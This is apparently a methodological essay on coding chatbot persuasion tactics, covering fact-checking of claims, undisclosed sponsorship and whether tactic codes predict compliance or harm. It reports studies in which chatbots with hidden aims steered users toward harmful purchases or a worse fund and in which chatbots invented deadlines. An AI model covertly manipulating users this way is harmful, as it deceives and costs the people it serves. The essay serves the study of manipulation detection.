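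For claims about the operator's own products, coders can borrow the method from the Old Bailey trials. A price list, timetable or stock record can serve as the numbered list of evidence, and the coder looks for any price, date or quantity that isn't on it. There is no complete list for claims about the wider world, such as what specialists recommend, so the coder has to look for a source and record the result and the date. The date matters because a deadline that was real in June may have disappeared from the website by August.

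Coders can learn some things by testing the chatbot that they can't learn from documents. If it says enrolment closes on Friday, the coder can open a new account the following week and ask again. If the deadline keeps moving to the next Friday, that suggests it is invented, or at least not firm. To check for sponsorship, the coder can put the same question to the underlying model without the operator's instructions. If the product appears only in the operator's version, the operator has probably told the chatbot to mention it, though a company may simply be listing its own stock. Proof of payment will usually have to come from contracts or the company.

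Coders can also easily miss a disclosure, because a line such as "Includes paid recommendations" may appear beside the chat window, where a file of messages won't capture it. To record whether the user could have known about a sponsor, they need screenshots as well as text.

Fact-checking creates a privacy problem, because people tell chatbots about their health, politics and families. Wardle and colleagues warn that the details in these conversations can identify people even without names. Coders can reduce the risk by giving the fact-checker only the sentence that contains the claim.

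### One message in four cases

A man recovering from a heart attack asks a health app's chatbot which exercise course he should join. The chatbot describes a twelve-week course and adds, "Most heart specialists recommend this, and enrolment closes Friday."

Under the rules given earlier, the message counts as authority and scarcity but not social proof, so its row of digits is 0 0 0 1 0 1 0.

Now suppose the same conversation takes place under four different sets of facts. In the case that is true and asked for, a published survey found that most heart specialists recommend the course, the list really does close on Friday, and nobody pays the app. In the sponsored case, the survey and the deadline are also real, but the provider pays the app for every enrolment, which the app doesn't disclose. In the false case, there is no such survey and people can join in any week. In the unverifiable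 case, the chatbot names no survey, the coder can't find one, and neither the provider nor the app answers questions.

| Context code | True and asked for | True but sponsored | False | Unverifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do most specialists recommend it? | Yes | Yes | No | Can't tell |
| Does enrolment close on Friday? | Yes | Yes | No | Can't tell |
| Did the user ask? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
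| Is there a sponsor? | No | Yes | No | Can't tell |
| Did the app disclose it? | Not applicable | No | Not applicable | Can't tell |

The same message in a chat about soup recipes would change the third row to "no" and nothing else.

In the sponsored case, the man gets good evidence and an accurate date, but no reason to wonder whether other courses would suit him as well or cost less. The coder can record this without deciding whether it is manipulation, which depends on the account of manipulation the reader accepts. In the false case, a hallucination and a deliberate lie get the same codes, and either one misleads the man who hurries to enrol.

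The approaches described above would record the four cases like this:

| Approach | True and asked for | True but sponsored | False | Unverifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label the cue and ignore truth | Authority, scarcity | Authority, scarcity | Authority, scarcity | Authority, scarcity |
| Require the cue to be true | Authority, scarcity | Authority, scarcity | Neither | No decision possible |
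| Sort strategies in advance, with a list of evidence | Expert endorsement, time pressure | Expert endorsement, time pressure | The same two, plus false information | The same two, plus false information if the list omits the claims |
| Rate manipulation from the text | One rating | Same rating | Same rating | Same rating |
| Record whether the user asked | Solicited | Solicited | Solicited | Solicited |

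None of the five rows separates the sponsored case from the honest one. Wei and colleagues' list has no strategy for hidden payment, so undisclosed sponsorship would be coded as aligned persuasion. The scheme also tends to treat unverifiable claims as false. That is fair for a prosecutor told to use only the supplied evidence, but not for a chatbot whose claim may come from a survey the coder couldn't find.

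Context codes should apply to each cue rather than to the whole message, because a message can combine a real survey with an invented deadline. A cue can also be true of something slightly different from what the chatbot recommends. If the survey asked specialists about exercise courses in general, most of them may never have heard of the course in the message. Coders would catch this with a relevance code that has them answer "Is the evidence about what the chatbot is recommending?"

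Coders should assign the tactic codes before anyone checks the facts, since a coder who has just learned that a survey is fake may start to see pressure and flattery in the rest of the conversation. Two people should then check the same sample of claims independently, because fact-checkers, like coders, can disagree.

Researchers also have to decide how to report the cues that nobody could check. Suppose coders find 200 appeals to authority, of which 90 are true, 30 are false and 80 can't be determined. The share of false appeals is between 15% and 55%. Reporting 25%, the share among the 120 that could be settled, assumes that the other 80 are false at the same rate. Their rate may well be higher, since a chatbot that has a real survey to cite can name it.

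## Does a principle code predict whether people comply?

If a code identifies a principle that works, people should comply more often when a persuader uses that principle. Agreement between coders doesn't test this, because two coders can agree that a message contains a deadline even if the deadline persuades nobody. A code can describe the text accurately, predict compliance or indicate harm, and it can do any one of these without the others. For example, a code can predict compliance without indicating harm, because a chatbot can persuade people to make good decisions.

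### A thousand requests for a donation

Petrova and colleagues tested whether principle codes predict donations. They used Wang and colleagues' conversations, in which one online worker tried to persuade another to donate to Save the Children. The persuaders were people, not chatbots, but the outcome of every conversation was recorded. Of the 1,017 people asked, 545 (53.6%) donated.

The team started from Cialdini's principles and 16 compliance-gaining strategies that Gerald Marwell and David Schmitt published in 1967, then added fear appeals, framing and emotional manipulation. The final list had 41 strategies in 11 categories, plus nine labels for greetings, logistics and other conversation management. Three language models, Qwen3, Mistral Small 3.2 and Phi-4, each labelled all 10,600 of the persuaders' messages, with up to five earlier messages as context. Each model chose a category and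 then one strategy within it, so it gave each message a single label. The main results use Qwen3's labels, and the other two models' labels serve as checks.

All seven principles are on the list, but Qwen3 used their labels for only 584 messages, or 5.5%. It labeled 232 messages as commitment, 191 as social proof, 88 as reciprocity, 53 as unity, 11 as liking, 7 as authority and 2 as scarcity. Much of what Cialdini would call authority was labeled "credibility appeal", which Qwen3 used for 683 messages. The team tested individual strategies only if they appeared in at least 20 dialogues. This excluded liking, scarcity and the code named "authority", so the study can't show whether those three labels predict compliance.

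The team first asked whether the 11 broad categories predict donation. None did so on its own after a correction for the number of tests. In a regression that combined the nine commonest categories, McFadden's pseudo R-squared was 0.015, and it ranged from 0.011 to 0.016 across the three annotators. The measure is:

pseudo R² = 1 − (log-likelihood with the codes / log-likelihood without them)

The log-likelihood is higher when a model gives higher probabilities to what actually happened. The pseudo R-squared is 0 if the codes don't help and 1 if they predict every donation with certainty. People often read 0.015 as 1.5% of the variation, though strictly it measures an improvement in probabilities. Predicting from the overall donation rate alone gives the actual outcomes a typical probability (geometric mean) of 50.1%, and adding the categories raises this to about 50.6%. Given one donor and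 one refuser, the regression would correctly pick the donor 58% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

The codes predict compliance poorly partly because they record only whether a category appears anywhere in a dialogue. Appeals to norms and values appear in 72% of dialogues, so a researcher learns very little from knowing that one occurred. The other person's replies were more informative. When the team added how positive and how interested those replies were, the pseudo R-squared rose to 0.082, which is still low.

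Individual strategies did better than categories. The team tested 22 of them, and at the usual 5% threshold about one would look significant by luck, so they corrected for this as well. Three strategies stood out:

| Code | Donated when it was present | Donated when it was absent | Gap in percentage points with Qwen3, Mistral, Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity | 72.2% | 52.2% | +20, +6, +10 |
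| Commitment and consistency | 63.5% | 51.2% | +12 with Qwen3 |
| Guilt induction | 32.7% | 56.0% | −23, −23, −24 |

The result for commitment is borderline. The paper reports it as not significant under the stricter of two corrections, but its table lists a corrected p-value of 0.049, which would just pass. The paper also had enough cases to test social proof and unity, and reports no significant result for either.

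### Did the tactic cause the donation?

Petrova and colleagues give an example of reciprocity from a dialogue that ended in a donation: "That's great! Every bit helps, I will match your donation myself." The first two words suggest that the other worker had already agreed to give. If so, the agreement led to the offer, and this reverse causality could produce the whole 20-point gap.

The example is also a doubtful case of reciprocity. An offer to match a donation depends on the donation, so under the rule given earlier it is a trade, like the kit bag that comes with a gym membership. The scheme's "pre-giving" code sounds closer to Cialdini's principle. It covers 57 messages, and the paper reports no significant result for it.

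The same bias could run in the opposite direction for guilt, because persuaders may turn to it when a conversation is going badly. Suppose guilt has no effect, and half of 1,000 invented targets are receptive and half are reluctant. Whatever the persuader does, 90% of the receptive targets and 20% of the reluctant ones donate. If persuaders try guilt on 20 receptive targets and 80 reluctant ones, 34 of those 100 donate (18 receptive and 16 reluctant), compared with 516 of the other 900, or 57%. This gap is nearly the same as the one in the real data, even though guilt has no effect in the example.

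The timing of guilt appeals fits this explanation fairly well. When the first guilt appeal came early in the dialogue, 45.9% donated, compared with 34.3% when it came in the middle and 15.6% when it came late. A persuader who first appeals to guilt late has presumably already heard several excuses. Only the late group differed significantly from dialogues without guilt appeals. However, the early group's donation rate was also ten points lower than in those dialogues, and with 37 early cases, the test could easily miss a modest real effect.

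The team favours a real effect as one explanation, citing reactance, the tendency to resist when someone threatens one's freedom to choose. Replies to guilt appeals were cool, averaging +0.02 on a scale from −1 to +1, compared with +0.37 for replies to persuasive messages overall and +0.54 for replies to commitment. Replies to unity averaged +0.23, among the three lowest, but there were only 43 cases.

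Among dialogues with equally positive and interested replies, the odds of donating were still 40% lower with guilt and 2.4 times as high with reciprocity. But these controls don't settle the question, because the team scored replies over the whole conversation. A guilt appeal that annoys someone lowers the score, so holding the score constant hides part of guilt's effect. Agreeing to donate raises the score, so the control also includes part of the outcome.

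### How guilt held up with only 16 shared dialogues

The three models agreed only moderately on strategies overall, and they seem to disagree badly on guilt. Qwen3 found guilt in 104 dialogues, Phi-4 in 36 and Mistral in 35, but all three flagged it in only 16 dialogues. Even so, the donation gap was about the same for each model.

Mistral and Phi-4 seem to have been stricter than Qwen3. They flagged fewer dialogues, and only about a dozen of those that either model flagged were not among Qwen3's 104. Donation rates were low throughout Qwen3's set. Of the 63 dialogues that only Qwen3 flagged, 30.2% ended in a donation, compared with 37.5% (six) of the 16 that all three models flagged.

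So the finding doesn't depend on one model's threshold for what counts as guilt. It is weaker evidence than three replications, though, because all three models labelled the same conversations, from 2019 or before, with the same outcomes. If persuaders turned to guilt appeals out of frustration with reluctant targets, all three sets of labels would reflect that.

Although the code was a shaky description, it predicted whether the dialogue ended in a donation. The data do not show that removing the guilt appeals would have raised more money.

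### Chatbots with and without a list of tactics

An experiment avoids reverse causality if it randomly assigns people to different kinds of persuasion. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, randomly assigned 233 people to one of three chatbots, all running on GPT-4o. The first tried to help the user. The second covertly tried to steer the user towards a particular harmful option. The third had the same hidden aim and was also given a list of established manipulation strategies from psychology and social science, though not Cialdini's list.

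Each participant worked through three hypothetical problems, either purchases (such as choosing a fitness tracker) or emotional difficulties (such as a conflict with a friend). Every problem had one good option and three harmful ones. A harmful purchase might be a product that doesn't exist, or one with a low initial price and subscription fees later. Participants rated the options, talked to the chatbot for at least ten turns, and rated them again.

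| Share of cases in which the participant switched to a harmful option | Helpful chatbot | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and list of strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Emotional problems | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |

(The paper's abstract gives slightly different figures for purchases, 35.8% for the helpful chatbot and 62.3% for the one with a hidden aim.)

The hidden aim made a large difference, but the team detected no effect from adding the list of strategies, and they conclude that a hidden objective is enough to influence people. This doesn't show that tactics are useless, because the chatbot without the list very likely used tactics of its own. It had instructions to reason about the user's beliefs, emotions and vulnerabilities and to select a strategy before each reply, and it earned points for success. The experiment compared a model that had a written list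 with one that relied on its training, and GPT-4o's training presumably already covered most of the list.

The null result is also imprecise. Each of the six groups had about 39 people and 116 decisions, so the list could have raised or lowered the rate of harmful switches by ten points without the experiment detecting it. Participants' ratings hint at opposite effects. For purchases, the list was associated with a larger shift towards the option the chatbot was pushing, and for emotional problems with a smaller shift.

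The chatbot with the list may also have been easier to spot. In written feedback about the purchases, 28.9% of its users mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked, compared with 13.2% for the other manipulative chatbot and none for the helpful one. The chatbot with the list used "pleasure induction" most often, in 45.8% of replies about emotional problems and 29.8% of those about purchases. Urgency, the strategy closest to scarcity, appeared in 3% of replies about purchases and 0.3% of those about emotional problems. A coder using the seven principles would probably have found little to label in this chatbot's conversations, even though it more than doubled the rate of bad choices.

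*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* also varied the chatbot's purpose, not its tactics, in a shopping experiment. One book in five was sponsored, so people choosing at random would pick a sponsored one about 20% of the time. When the chatbot was told to persuade, more than half of participants picked one, even when warned at the start that it would promote certain products. Participants could then keep the book or take a dollar, and those the chatbot had persuaded valued their choice at least as much as people who had chosen without persuasion. They had apparently come to like the book as well as complying with the chatbot.

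### Varying one principle at a time

To find out whether a principle works in a chatbot's messages, researchers have to vary that principle and keep the rest of the conversation the same. The simplest way is to use a fixed script. In *Will you donate money to a chatbot?* (2024), participants talked to what looked like an animal charity's chatbot while a researcher in another room typed its replies from a script. The script used either emotional or logical appeals, chosen at random, so the researcher couldn't switch to emotion when someone hesitated. Neither appeal is one of the seven principles, but the same design would work for reciprocity or scarcity.

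*When LLMs Manipulate* (Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing the principles themselves. Each of 120 participants did twelve tasks with chatbot replies that used an authority, emotional urgency, social proof, an appeal to the common good, or none of these. The researchers scored participants' responses from 0 to 1 on a "behavioral vulnerability index". Authority scored highest at 0.58, followed by urgency at 0.53, social proof at 0.49 and the common good at 0.46, compared with 0.22 for the neutral replies.

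The index behind these figures is a weighted sum of compliance, poorly calibrated trust and emotional reaction, so a participant who found a fake deadline upsetting and refused could still get a high score. The urgency condition also mixes scarcity with fear and time pressure. Some of the statistics are inconsistent. The paper gives the correlation between the strength of the manipulation and the index as 0.71 in one place and 0.90 in another. It reports an effect size (partial eta squared) of 0.41 for the difference between conditions, but its F statistic, 28.41 with 4 and 476 degrees of freedom, implies about 0.19. The ranking of the principles deserves little weight until someone repeats the experiment and reports compliance separately.

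A principle's effect may also depend on something a transcript doesn't show. *Simulating Human Behavior with the Psychological-mechanism Agent* (2025) gives the human results of the original foot-in-the-door experiment, in which 52.8% of people who had carried out a small request agreed to a larger one, compared with 33.3% of those who had only agreed to the small request and 22.2% of those with no earlier contact. Coders who read a chatbot's conversations can see a user agree to something, but usually not whether he did it. The visitor who signs the gym's pledge to exercise every day in June gets the commitment code whether or not he exercises, though the pledge's effect on his later decisions could be quite different in the two cases.

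The cue may not be in the persuader's messages. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) describes an experiment with 480 people in Japan on conformity, which is close to social proof. One agent recommends an activity while a second agent, Yuu, argues against it. The idea, as the title indicates, is that the human will follow once Yuu gives way. Someone who coded only the persuader's messages would find no social proof there.

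The strength of a cue matters as well as its presence, at least for machines. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) measured the effect of sellers' cues on AI shopping agents as an equivalent price difference. Authority was worth 19.8%, while four versions of social proof, from weak to very strong, were worth 0.7%, 1.3%, 12.9% and 21.4%. A yes-or-no code gives all four versions the same label, although the strongest had about thirty times the effect of the weakest.

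The agent preferred the product marked as scarce when prices were equal, but scarcity was worth only 1.6%. A researcher who had tested only equal prices would have called scarcity a strong cue. With people, too, a deadline might settle a choice between two similar gyms but not persuade someone to choose one that costs £10 a month more, so the question of whether scarcity increases compliance has no single answer. Shopping agents aren't people, though, and the paper contrasts this result with scarcity's reputation for influencing human shoppers.

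Whether a code predicts success can depend on whether the persuader has an opponent. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* compared the principles in persuaders' messages with whether those persuaders won over the other agents. Liking was associated with success when there was one persuader (by 10 to 13 percentage points), but with failure when a second persuader argued the other side (by 3 to 7 points). For GPT-4o, authority was strongly associated with failure when the model had no opponent (19 points), but the association disappeared when it had one.

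These are correlations between models. Both the choice of principle and how easily the agents changed their minds varied enormously by topic, so a principle could be correlated with success without causing it. The researchers also tested individual messages against the outcome of the whole run. Messages in the same run share that outcome, so they aren't independent, and the results look more certain than they are.

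Cialdini's experiments showed long before chatbots that some cues influence people in some settings. None of these studies cleanly estimates how much a given principle adds to human compliance when a chatbot uses it. Even if such an estimate existed, a code that records only whether a principle is present would be a poor way to apply it.

### Compliance and harm

In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), participants chose between two virtual index funds, one strictly better than the other, a design that separates a chatbot's influence from harm. When the chatbot promoted the better fund, the share of people choosing it rose by over 20 percentage points. When it promoted the worse one, the share choosing the better fund fell by almost 30 points. Presenting the chatbot as a bank's, with the bank's interest disclosed, didn't reduce its influence.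 Human advisers who had an incentive to promote a fund also steered people towards it, but significantly less.

The chatbot persuaded people in both cases but harmed them in only one. A code that predicted its success would appear in both the good and the bad advice, so counting it wouldn't show which customers ended up worse off. Sabour and colleagues could report harm only because they had decided beforehand which options were harmful, and a codebook for tactics doesn't specify that.

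A code can also be associated with lower compliance. Guilt induction, which Petrova and colleagues describe as psychologically manipulative, went with fewer donations. That doesn't make guilt less of a worry, because the objection to it concerns how it works on a person, and someone who refuses to donate may still feel worse afterward. High compliance isn't a sign of harm in these conversations either, since the money went to a children's charity.

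An extension of the fund experiment could test whether the social proof code predicts both compliance and harm. The chatbot would promote the better fund to half the participants and the worse fund to the other half. Within each half, it would randomly add or omit the sentence "Most financial advisers choose this fund." If the sentence increased the promoted fund's share of choices equally in both halves, the code would predict compliance but be useless as a sign of harm. If the sentence had a larger effect for the better fund because people checked it against the figures, it would be helping them choose. It would be worrying if the sentence had an effect only for the worse fund, which the researchers could detect only because they knew which fund was worse.
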